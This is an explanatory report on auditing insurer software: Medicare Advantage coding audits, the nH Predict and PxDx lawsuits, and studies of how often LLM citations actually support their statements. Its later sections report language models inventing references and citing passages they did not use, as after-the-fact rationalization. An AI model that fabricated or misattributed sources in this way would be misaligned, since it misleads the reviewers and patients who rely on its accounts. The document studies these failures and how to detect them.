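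In May 2025, CMS announced that it would use "advanced systems" to flag unsupported diagnoses and human coders to verify them. It planned to increase the number of contracts it audits each year from about 60 to all 550 or so, and the number of coders from 40 to about 2,000. The court ruled four months later. Mintz (2025), a law firm, questioned whether auditing every contract made sense if CMS couldn't project the results, and Law360's *Humana Inc. et al v. Becerra et al* also cast doubt on the plan.

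If CMS's human coders read only the diagnoses its software flags, they will miss any unsupported ones it doesn't flag. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are unsupported, and the software flags 120, of which 90 are unsupported. The coders would clear the 30 false alarms, which protects the insurer, but they would never see the other 10 unsupported diagnoses. The announcement gave no error rates for the software. CMS should have coders read a random share of the unflagged diagnoses and publish how often the software flagged supported diagnoses and how often it missed unsupported ones, especially if it intends to recover hundreds of thousands of dollars for each rejected code. Insurers should do the same with the codes their own software doesn't flag.

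### A supporting page without a treated condition

A code can pass every step of the audit and still describe an illness that nobody treated. The clearest examples come from cases under the False Claims Act, which lets the government and whistleblowers sue those who knowingly overcharge the government.

In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that affiliates of Kaiser Permanente, which runs both health plans and clinics, would pay $556 million to settle allegations about their diagnosis codes. According to the government, Kaiser searched patients' histories for diagnoses it had not yet submitted, then pressed doctors to add them to the notes of past visits, sometimes more than a year later. The government alleged that many of these conditions had nothing to do with the visit. Kaiser did not admit liability and described the case as a dispute about documentation requirements.

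If the allegations are right, the page existed, a doctor had signed it, and it named the condition. A coder who read only the final text would have accepted it. The evidence against it was in the record's history, which showed when the text was added, what message prompted the addition and what the note originally said. Drug inspectors would recognise the problem, since the note wasn't contemporaneous. RADV reviewers should get the edit history of any note changed after the visit, and any insurer request that led to the change. The same history will matter when software drafts the note.

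Some diagnoses can be traced to a genuine medical record even though the patient received no treatment for them. In October 2024 the inspector general estimated that insurers received $7.5 billion for 2023 from diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments, often done by a visiting nurse at home, or in chart reviews linked to them. The members had no other visit, test or procedure for those conditions that year. The payment data can't show whether a diagnosis was wrong or the patient had a serious illness that nobody followed up. CMS could ask for a second piece of evidence, such as a prescription, a test or a follow-up visit, before it pays for a diagnosis from an assessment. The rule would need an exception for patients with a documented refusal of treatment.

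In its long-running suit against UnitedHealth, the government sought about $2.1 billion, alleging that the company ignored its own chart reviews. It argued that when UnitedHealth's coders read a chart and did not find a diagnosis that a doctor had submitted, the company should have known that the code was unsupported. In March 2025 a special master, a lawyer appointed by the court to assess the case, recommended a ruling for UnitedHealth because the government had not proved that the codes were unsupported. When a coder does not record a diagnosis, the chart may lack it, the coder may have missed it, or another chart may contain it. If a review log had recorded which pages the coder read and marked each code checked but not found as "not supported", the claim would have been much easier to prove or refute.

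## The nH Predict lawsuit: reconstructing how coverage was denied

UnitedHealth also faces a lawsuit over how it decided to stop paying for care. In May 2022 Gene Lokken, a Wisconsin member of one of its Medicare Advantage plans, went into hospital with a fractured leg and ankle. He later moved to a skilled nursing facility, where patients get daily nursing or rehabilitation. According to the lawsuit, UnitedHealth stopped covering this care after about 19 days. Lokken has since died. His estate and seven other plaintiffs are suing in federal court in Minnesota. They want to represent everyone who lost benefits because of nH Predict, a program that forecasts what patients will need after they leave hospital.

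The program belongs to naviHealth, which began reviewing care for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019 and became part of the group in May 2020.

### Two accounts of the same program

In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, Morbey and colleagues (2026) argue that nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment. They allege that UnitedHealth calls the program's outputs recommendations but lets them determine coverage, and that it disciplines or fires staff who deviate from them.

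UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) presents the program as a planning aid. The program uses data from past stays in skilled nursing facilities to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much therapy they will need and what help they will need at home. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, use the estimates to plan the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care. They can approve more days in the facility but can't deny them. If a coordinator can't establish that a stay is still medically necessary, a medical director, who is a physician, reviews the case and decides. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and about 122 medical directors.

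Both accounts could be partly right, because coordinators also use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of a patient's coverage. Suppose the program forecasts a stay of 17 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 15 instead of day 25. A physician may still decide on medical grounds whether to end coverage, but the question comes up ten days earlier because of the forecast. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. They are also clinical staff, so this kind of influence might not break any promise to the patient.

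### A promise that only records can test

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the other two continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith. He reasoned that a court can decide these just by comparing what UnitedHealth did with its Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a plan's terms. According to that document, "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions about members' care.

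The court therefore has to find out who ended Lokken's coverage and what that person relied on. It doesn't have to decide whether he needed a twentieth day in the facility. His medical record wouldn't show who made the decision or on what basis. A denial made by a program could breach the contract even if the record showed that he was ready to go home. UnitedHealth would have kept its promise about who decides if a physician had ended his coverage, even wrongly and after a careless reading of the record.

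The case therefore mainly concerns the third question in this reference, whether a source produced a statement. A physician could take the end date from the forecast and then search the nursing notes for a reason. The denial letter would cite real notes, and those notes might support the denial. Wallat and colleagues found the same pattern in LLM citations, and it is at least as hard to detect in a person.

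The plaintiffs also rely on a second promise, that the insurer will explain a refusal in writing. UnitedHealth replies that patients receive a standard notice when coverage is ending and a detailed explanation if they appeal. A patient who doesn't appeal may therefore never learn the specific reasons.

The case got past the Medicare Act because it rests on the plan's wording, but UnitedHealth could remove the sentence about clinical staff from next year's document. A member who then lost coverage would have a much weaker contract claim.

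### What naviHealth recorded

For patients not yet in a skilled nursing facility, the insurer decides in advance whether to cover the stay. UnitedHealth asserts in its memorandum that medical directors "have never relied on nH Predict" to deny these requests for coverage, and cites paragraph 22 of a sworn declaration by Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president. That paragraph contains no such statement. In it, Druga explains that from 2019 reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request to a medical director, and that naviHealth ended this practice in May 2023. In the previous paragraph she declares that naviHealth does not use the program to deny care, but she uses the present tense.

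The brief's citation is valid but doesn't support its claim, which is also a familiar fault in LLM output. Druga's paragraph doesn't prove the plaintiffs' case either, because staff can run a report that the physician never opens. But the plaintiffs can use it to work out what to look for. For requests that naviHealth referred before May 2023, there should be a report from about the time of the referral, and the file may show whether the physician received it.

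UnitedHealth used another record to dispute the allegation that it refused to approve inpatient rehabilitation for Frank Perry, one of the plaintiffs. It says its records show that it granted the request, and it filed a "Medical Director Review Form" from September 2023 under seal. If the form is genuine and complete, it settles whether UnitedHealth approved the request.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) includes a proposed answer to the complaint that dates the coverage decisions from Perry's earlier stay in a skilled nursing facility. Perry received a notice of non-coverage on 10 May 2023, and an appeal overturned that decision on 13 May. UnitedHealth issued a new notice on 15 May, and Perry lost two appeals against it. His condition may have improved between 13 and 15 May, or someone may have reissued the first decision. Only a dated reassessment, with the notes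 it was based on, would show which happened.

Other records, such as personnel files, are poor. The plaintiffs asked for disciplinary files to find out whether naviHealth punished staff who departed from the forecasts. A personnel director declared that the files sit in at least three databases, that pulling one employee's records takes at least an hour, and that the records generally don't include managers' notes. An employee's reason for leaving may be coded only as "voluntary" or "involuntary", so if naviHealth dismissed a coordinator for approving too many days, the official file might not show it.

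The wording of a request also matters. The plaintiffs asked for documents that would identify how many claims UnitedHealth had processed with nH Predict. The company first replied that there were none, because it doesn't use the program to make coverage decisions. A request for the number of members with an nH Predict report in their file would have been harder to avoid.

### The order of 9 March 2026

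UnitedHealth wanted to begin with only the question of whether the program replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and the two sides then disagreed about what UnitedHealth had to hand over for the whole proposed class. She settled most of that dispute in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which covers seven categories.

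| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | It need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | Claims policies and staff training for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017; documents and messages that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Policies for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals; documents on compliance with general medical standards |
| Development | How the program works, its design goals and expected benefits; the names of its developers | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
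| Purchase of naviHealth | Papers on buying the company to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings from those claims | The value, revenue and profits of its businesses |
| Investigations | Papers on government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation and discipline records since November 2017 for coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
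| Oversight | The AI Review Board's papers on nH Predict; its members' names | Nothing in this category |
| Notices of non-coverage | Names and contact details of the staff involved in notices for 300 members; the names of those who trained staff to use nH Predict | The same staff details for the whole proposed class |

UnitedHealth argued that nothing from before July 2019 was relevant, because it didn't use nH Predict until then. Elkins disagreed, since a change in training, incentives or denials when UnitedHealth began using the program could be circumstantial evidence of the program's effect. This was the right decision, because plaintiffs with records only from the years with nH Predict would have nothing to compare them with.

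The oversight documents may be the most useful because they predate any lawsuit over a particular decision. If the board approved nH Predict only for planning discharges, a later instruction to follow its forecasts would be strong evidence against UnitedHealth. If the board tested whether physicians decided independently and found that they did, that would help the defence considerably. According to Morbey and colleagues, UnitedHealth first replied that it had no "Responsible AI Board", then later acknowledged it as the Artificial Intelligence Review Board. They also complain that UnitedHealth's list of people who trained medical directors grew from four names to six, and that the company confirmed two more only after the plaintiffs had found them independently. Whatever the reason, a dated list of who held each role would have prevented this dispute.

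### What an outsider can reconstruct

The plaintiffs can use these documents to learn what UnitedHealth built the program to do, what savings it expected and how it instructed its staff. They can also question the people who handled particular denials. But they can't rerun nH Predict on Lokken's case, because they won't have the data, the rules or the code.

That loss matters less if naviHealth kept the report it generated for each patient, because the plaintiffs can then read the forecast without recalculating it. Even with the source code, they couldn't tell whether a physician followed the forecast. Without the rules and guidelines, however, they can't tell why the program predicted 17 days for one patient and 25 for another, or whether it ignored something important in a patient's record. If naviHealth didn't keep the reports, the case for handing over the code would be much stronger.

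For each denial, the plaintiffs should try to compare the forecast, the coordinator's referral, the physician's review form and the facility's notes. Suppose the program predicted 17 days, coverage ended on day 17, and the notes from day 16 show that the patient still needed two people's help to stand. The review form supports UnitedHealth if the physician discussed those notes and explained why the patient could get the therapy elsewhere, but it supports the plaintiffs if the only reason given is that the patient had reached the expected length of stay.

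One case like this could be a coincidence, and even many matching dates would prove little, because an accurate forecast will often match the day a patient is ready to leave. The informative cases are patients who recovered more slowly than the program predicted. Physicians using their own judgment would usually have extended coverage for these patients, so if coverage ended on the predicted date anyway, the physicians probably weren't using their own judgment.

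The 300 members could supply enough cases for this test. With a random sample of that size, an estimated share near 50% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. But for these members the order requires staff names, not patient files, and it doesn't require that the members be chosen at random. UnitedHealth Group had offered the records of a statistically valid random sample, and says the plaintiffs never responded. The plaintiffs should accept the offer if it is still open, provided they can check how UnitedHealth drew the sample and the records include the nH Predict reports.

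Denial rates are weaker evidence. The plaintiffs cite a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth's staff and software arrived together, so the figures don't show how much of the increase was due to nH Predict rather than stricter reviewers. naviHealth also worked for UnitedHealth during half of 2019, which makes that year an imperfect baseline.

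Denials for inpatient rehabilitation would be a useful comparison. naviHealth reviews those requests too, but Druga declares that it doesn't use nH Predict for them. If denials rose just as fast there, the program is a less likely cause. Elkins excluded the policies for those facilities because the plaintiffs had no evidence that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in them, but the comparison would be useful because the program wasn't used. Yearly totals of requests and denials would have been enough, and UnitedHealth could have provided them with little effort.

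The plaintiffs also claim that patients win more than 80% of appeals against prior authorization denials. UnitedHealth says in its proposed answer that this figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even a figure for UnitedHealth alone would mostly show that many of the appealed denials were wrong, while the surviving claims depend on who made the denials.

### Where the case stands

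Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. In May, *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (Elkins, 2026) moved the deadline to 6 May for the staff names and the documents on government investigations, and to 20 May for the disciplinary records.

By 10 August 2026 neither side had deposed a witness, according to UnitedHealth Group. The exchange of evidence was due to continue for about nine more months. The plaintiffs were due to seek class certification in early 2027, and a trial is unlikely before February 2028. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' decisions.

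In the latest dispute, UnitedHealth says that in April the plaintiffs disclosed a new theory that the company gave the government misleading forecasts of how much care members would use and so obtained payment rates that were too high. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed rate doctrine, which bars plaintiffs from recovering damages by challenging a rate that a regulator has approved. The new theory has little to do with who denied Lokken's care, but in the same round of requests the plaintiffs asked for anything UnitedHealth had told the government about its use of nH Predict. An old description of the program, written for a regulator, could be valuable evidence.

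The delay makes written records more important. Estate representatives have replaced two more plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull. By 2028, a physician who signed a denial in 2022 will probably remember nothing about it.

### Timing records in the PxDx case

Plaintiffs suing another insurer, Cigna, began with evidence that the Lokken plaintiffs don't appear to have. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Patients sued in California that July, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and argued that nobody can review a medical file in a second.

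The system, PxDx, compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. If the codes don't match, a doctor can reject the claim along with many others in one batch. The average of 1.2 seconds may therefore be the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it. That helps the plaintiffs, since it suggests that the doctors didn't open the individual files.

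Cigna replied that PxDx only matches codes and involves no AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive procedures, and that it runs after treatment and so denies nobody care. The point about AI is probably right, but it doesn't answer the complaint. If Cigna promised that a doctor would judge medical necessity, using a simple lookup table breaks that promise as much as using an LLM would. The point about timing is fair, but a patient who has already had the test may have to pay for it. Cigna's best argument would be that some claims need no medical judgment. If a plan never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, the codes are enough to decide the claim. But a doctor has to look at the patient's record if coverage depends on the patient's condition.

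In 2025 a federal judge let part of the suit continue. Morbey and colleagues note that in the same ruling the judge considered sworn declarations on whether PxDx had processed certain plaintiffs' claims. An insurer that records which tool handled each claim can answer that question in minutes, but a patient usually has no way to check the answer.

Timestamps are better evidence that a physician didn't review a medical record than that they did. A physician who signed a denial four seconds after opening a 400-page record didn't read it, unless they had read it earlier or outside the system. But leaving the record open for 40 minutes doesn't prove that the physician read it. A log of which pages the physician opened is more informative, because investigators can compare it with the reasons in the denial. A short review can be adequate if it covered the relevant pages.

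Insurers should be wary of setting a minimum review time, since staff can meet it by leaving a file open. Comparing reviewers' times would work better. If most physicians take about 12 minutes on a disputed nursing stay and one regularly takes 30 seconds, an auditor can start with that physician's files.

The March order in the Lokken case doesn't mention access logs or review times. The plaintiffs should ask for both, at least for the 300 members. The most useful fact would be whether the physician opened the nH Predict report before the clinical notes, after them, or not at all.

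### Rules that require an individual decision

UnitedHealth has to follow federal rules regardless of the terms in its plan documents. Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), a Medicare Advantage insurer must base medical necessity decisions on Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), a physician or another health professional with suitable expertise must review a case before the insurer denies coverage on medical grounds.

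CMS applied these rules to software in guidance it issued in February 2024. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but it can't end coverage on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition and find that the patient no longer qualifies for that level of care. UnitedHealth's process fits this guidance if the company's account of nH Predict is accurate, but not if the plaintiffs' account is.

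The rules also require some documentation. When a patient files a fast appeal against the end of coverage, the insurer must explain the decision with facts specific to that patient and bears the burden of proving it correct. Under 42 CFR 422.137, a committee led by a medical director must approve the insurer's utilization review policies and record the reasons for them. But none of these provisions expressly requires an insurer to keep the forecast a reviewer saw or log what the reviewer opened. An insurer could therefore explain its decision in every appeal and still have no evidence of how it reached that decision.

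California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is more explicit about software. An AI tool or algorithm used in utilization review must take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances and can't rely solely on group data. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional, not the tool, can deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history.

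SB 1120 also opens the tool itself to inspection, but only by state regulators during audits or compliance reviews. Patients have no right to see it. This division is reasonable because a regulator can examine a program's rules on behalf of every patient it affects while protecting trade secrets. It helps only if the regulator inspects the tool and has staff who can understand what they find. As with the NAIC's questionnaires, the regulator would also need a sample of individual decisions.

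Other states have passed similar laws. Texas prohibits utilization reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision, even in part, and allows its insurance commissioner to audit and inspect their use of such systems at any time. Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and to exercise independent judgment, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

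These state laws would probably not have helped Lokken, even if Wisconsin had passed one. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, which is also why Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims. CMS could close the gap instead. It should require insurers to keep any forecast or recommendation available to the person who denied care, and a log of which documents that person opened and when. naviHealth already produces the reports, so keeping them with the decision would cost little.

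## Answers with citations: how they are produced and how often the source supports them

A log of the pages a physician opened is more useful if the physician knew where to look. Many LLM systems attach a citation to each sentence to help the physician find the evidence. In the rehabilitation case, a link to page 212 would follow the sentence about walking 50 metres unaided. But a wrong link looks the same as a right one, so the reviewer needs to know how the system makes its links and how often the cited page supports the sentence.

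### How a system attaches a source

Designs vary, but a system that cites from a fixed set of documents usually works in five steps.

1. Software splits the documents into passages and gives each an identifier, such as "copy 2, page 212, passage 3". Short passages allow precise citations but can separate a line from its heading, and "walk 50 m unaided" means something different under "Goals for discharge". Passages from a corrected record need new identifiers, or old citations will lead to new text.
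2. The software searches for passages that match the request. Some systems count shared words, and others compare numerical representations of meaning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had an LLM pick sections from a list of summaries, and it found the right section more often than either method.
3. The software puts the passages and their identifiers into the prompt and instructs the model to cite one after each statement. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model must also copy a short quotation from the passage.
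4. Ordinary code checks that every cited identifier was in the prompt and that every quotation occurs in its passage.
5. A second model or a person compares the statement with the cited passage and judges whether the passage supports it. The method in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* checks each fact in a long answer separately, which helps when a source supports only half a sentence.

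If an answer fails a check, the system can send the model an error message and request a new version. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, built such a loop for banks, with messages such as "your total amount conflicts with evidence e_T3". An insurer that uses this method should keep the rejected drafts, as a drug laboratory keeps its failed test results.

In step 3, the model generates the identifier the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, so the identifier does not record which passage influenced the wording. Some suppliers offer more precise links. Anthropic's citation feature, for example, returns exact character positions in the source, according to *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). This helps the reader find the passage, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the sentence.

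### Citing while writing or searching afterwards

Other systems write the whole answer first and then search for a passage that resembles each sentence. Wallat and colleagues regard such citations as unfaithful by design, because the search happens after the answer is written. A citation the model writes along with the sentence may reflect the source it used, but is not guaranteed to.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient's Information Needs related to Clinical Course* compares both approaches on questions about hospital notes, along with a third, in which the model is meant to write only from sentences chosen beforehand. The third approach suits claims work best because a reviewer can inspect the chosen sentences before the model writes, although the model can still add something that isn't in them.

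Searching for sources after a sentence is written can still produce good evidence, but a search for passages resembling "walked 50 metres unaided" favours pages that agree with it and may skip a nurse's note about a walking frame. The system should therefore also search for passages that contradict the sentence. Torres and colleagues require their model to list contradicting and missing evidence separately from supporting evidence, and insurers should adopt this requirement for any summary that could lead to a denial.

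### Sources that do not exist

In May 2025 a US government commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. It cited more than 500 studies and other sources, seven of which appear not to exist, according to NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist*. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, whom the report names as first author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents, said she had not written it. The report also cited a paper on asthma drugs to support a claim about overprescribing. When reporters searched for the paper's exact title, the only result was the MAHA report.

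The number of faulty citations in a report depends on whether the count includes real papers whose findings are misstated or only papers that don't exist. *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025), an article on the fact-checking site PolitiFact, lists four nonexistent titles and three papers whose findings the MAHA report misstated. Experts told PolitiFact that such errors are typical of generative AI. The government called them formatting errors and replaced the citations.

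In the second case, Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province short of nurses and doctors, paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health workforce plan. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that do not exist or appear not to. Deloitte used one of them to argue that paying staff to stay costs less than recruiting and training new ones. Martha MacLeod, named as a co-author of that paper, said her team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and never had the financial data for one.

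According to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, Deloitte replied that AI did not write the plan but was "selectively used to support a small number of research citations". Deloitte promised to correct the citations and said the findings would not change. If that account is right, at least some of the claims were probably made first, and someone then used AI to find references for them. The province had paid for a plan based on evidence, but a finding that stays the same when its source turns out not to exist did not depend on that source. Such a finding may still be true.

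Checking only that links worked would have missed some errors. For a supposed paper on the workload of respiratory therapists, Deloitte's plan linked to a real article on a different subject on the right journal's website. Onweller and colleagues had 14 models answer 130 research questions with web searches, and at least 94% of the links from the leading commercial models worked. A better check would compare the title and authors in the citation with those on the linked page. Either organisation could have done this for every reference in a few days, even by hand.

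### Finding quotations with code

Checking citations is easier when the system holds all the documents itself. Möller (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*, used software and LLMs to search 56,198 pages from 84 websites for passages needing expert review. A typical problem might be a promise of a benefit that leaves out a condition. The in-depth reviews produced 35,998 records, and code searched the saved page text for each record's quotation.

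The code found the quotation in 31,347 records (87.1%) and did not find it in 4,631. Another 20 had no quotation status. Other checks downgraded records with incomplete legal or source support and sent unclear but important cases for further review. The records without a located quotation stayed in the workload, and Möller requires someone to examine them before any public use. Keeping them is better than deleting them, because the model may have identified a real problem but copied the sentence badly.

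The exact matching rules are proprietary, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 4,631 quotations the model invented and how many failed for a trivial reason, such as a hyphen at the end of a line. Zhang and colleagues published their criteria, which allow differences in capital letters and minor symbols, and an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Allowing an ellipsis is risky in medical text, because "The patient can walk … unaided" would pass even if the missing words were "50 metres with a frame but not".

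The share of located quotations also varied by subject. It was 92% for records on legal framing but 68% for records on contradictions, perhaps because a contradiction involves two passages and one quotation can't capture both.

Möller stresses that finding a quotation confirms only that the words occur on the page. The page may be out of date, and a model trained before the law changed may have the same outdated information.

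### Sources that do not support the statement

The MAHA report also misused papers that do exist. It cited a review of antidepressants as evidence that therapy alone works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. One of the review's statisticians told NOTUS that the review had not covered psychotherapy. A reader who looked up the reference would have found a real paper on roughly the right subject.

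In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used a program called SourceCheckup to measure how often cited sources support LLMs' medical statements. An earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports a test of five LLMs on 1,200 medical questions, covering more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. For GPT-4 with retrieval, around 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported.

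GPT-4 was also the judge, and it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. If the doctors were right in every disagreement, and GPT-4 wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected statements at the same 12% rate, then a measured rate of 30% unsupported statements would correspond to a true rate of about 24%. That is still far too high for a doctor who wants to rely on an answer without opening the sources.

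Newer models cite more precisely, but their quotations often leave out part of the evidence. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models the same retrieved sections from four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and asked 222 questions answerable from the guidelines. Another LLM judged each statement, given only the question, the statement and its quotations. The table gives results for seven of the models as shares of all the factual statements each model wrote.

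| Model | With a correctly copied quotation | Fully supported by its quotations | Supported after a search of the sections provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

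Most of the shortfall came from details missing from the quotation. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks of pregnancy to lower the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. Less often, a model turned a "should" into a "must", extended advice for diabetics to all patients, or presented an association as a cause. Quotations very rarely contradicted the statement.

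The last column comes from a second search, in which an LLM looked for the missing evidence in the sections the model had received. For Claude Opus 5, support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, so the model had received much of the missing evidence but quoted too little of it. Long sentences explain part of the problem, but Claude Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Most models improved when the researchers changed the prompt to require a quotation for every point in a sentence, a change that any hospital with such a system can make in an afternoon.

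These figures probably overstate how well the models perform, since the questions were synthetic and the researchers knew that the guidelines contained the answers. A 400-page patient record is less orderly and may not contain the answer. The judge agreed closely with two human readers on 70 sampled cases, but both readers had co-written the paper. The test also measures support rather than medical correctness, so a statement that is now wrong can pass if an outdated guideline supports it.

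Cited sources support a smaller share of statements in open-ended research. In Onweller and colleagues' test, the pages cited by the leading commercial models supported only 39% to 77% of statements, even though the links nearly always worked. Support also fell as the models searched more. For GPT-5.4, it dropped from 79% with at most two tool calls, such as web searches, to 17% with 150 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, it dropped from 80% to 58%.

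The scoring method may account for part of this decline. Onweller and colleagues treat a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, so a long report with few citations could score badly even if each citation supports the sentence next to it. Citation accuracy was higher, from 78% to 94%, on a benchmark of research tasks mentioned in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Such percentages are useful for comparing products only if the tests count the same thing.

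Claims reviewers who search the record narrowly may miss the nurse's note, but if the decline is real, a wide search may lead the model to mix up its sources. A sensible compromise is to search widely, let software or a person choose a small set of passages, and have the model write from those.

People also cite sources that don't support their claims. *Med-V1* (2026) describes an automatic check of 57,000 pairs of statements and sources from clinical practice guidelines. In one example, a guideline claimed an improvement in physical function at 12 weeks that the cited study did not support. Such mistakes are a reason to run the same checks on summaries that people write. They don't justify accepting AI models' error rates, because the same paper reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 both produced fewer supported claims than human experts.

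### A controlled comparison on bank alerts

Torres and colleagues kept the same task, from banking, and changed the system around the model. In this task, monitoring software flags possible money laundering, and an analyst decides whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching or escalate it, and gives written reasons. Utilization review is similar in that someone reads a file, makes a decision and has to justify it later.

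The main dataset contains 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million synthetic transactions, modelled on a real bank's data. Where the data had dates, the researchers used the earliest 70% of alerts for training, the next 10% for tuning and the latest 20% for testing. They compared older methods that don't write explanations with three LLM systems: one without retrieval, one with retrieval, and one with retrieval and counterfactual checks. In a counterfactual check, the system removes or changes a fact, reruns the model and tests whether the decision and its citations change accordingly.

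| System | Citation validity | Evidence support | Responds properly when key evidence is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without retrieval | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| LLM with retrieval | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| LLM with retrieval and counterfactual checks | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

Retrieval improved the citations most. Part of that gain may come from how validity is measured, because a citation counts as valid only if its identifier is in the retrieved evidence, and the first system had no retrieval. The paper describes an automatic verifier for all three systems, so the improvement in the last row comes from the counterfactual checks. It is odd that any invalid citations remained, because code can detect a nonexistent identifier every time, and a system that withheld every failed answer would score 1.00. Perhaps the system stopped after a few repairs and kept the faulty answer, but the paper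 doesn't explain this.

The support score also needs careful reading, because Torres and colleagues count a sentence as supported if the cited evidence contains the names and numbers it mentions. By that test, an entry reading "walked 50 m with frame" could count as support for "walked 50 m unaided", because the patient and the distance match. The researchers acknowledge that the measure is imperfect and that expert review would be stronger. They also don't name the LLMs they used, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

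If sources support 88% of the statements an insurer's system writes, a 40-statement report about a claim would contain about five unsupported statements on average. This assumes that the rate for synthetic bank alerts also applies to medical records and that the statements are about as difficult as those in the study.

If errors were also independent of each other, the chance of a report with no unsupported statements would be 0.88⁴⁰, or about 0.6%. Real errors tend to cluster because one misread page can spoil several sentences. More reports would therefore be free of errors, and others would have far more than five. With independent errors, each statement would need about a 99.7% chance of being supported for nine reports in ten to be fully supported.

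Spot checks are a weak safeguard at this error rate. If five of the 40 statements lack support and the reviewer checks five at random, the reviewer has a 49% chance of missing all five unsupported statements. Checking ten reduces that to 22%. A reviewer who is about to deny care should instead check every statement the denial depends on, which may be only three or four.

### Sources the model did not use

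Citation faithfulness, meaning whether the model used the source it cites, is harder to test than whether the source supports the answer. Wallat and colleagues distinguished the two and tested faithfulness using Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents, and questions that Wikipedia could answer. They took a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. A model that cites what it used should not cite that passage merely because it now contains the phrase.

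When the original phrase appeared again in a new answer, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if it was relevant but not previously cited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The 57% is therefore the share of citations that followed planted words in one version of the test, not the share of all citations that the model attached afterwards.

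*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

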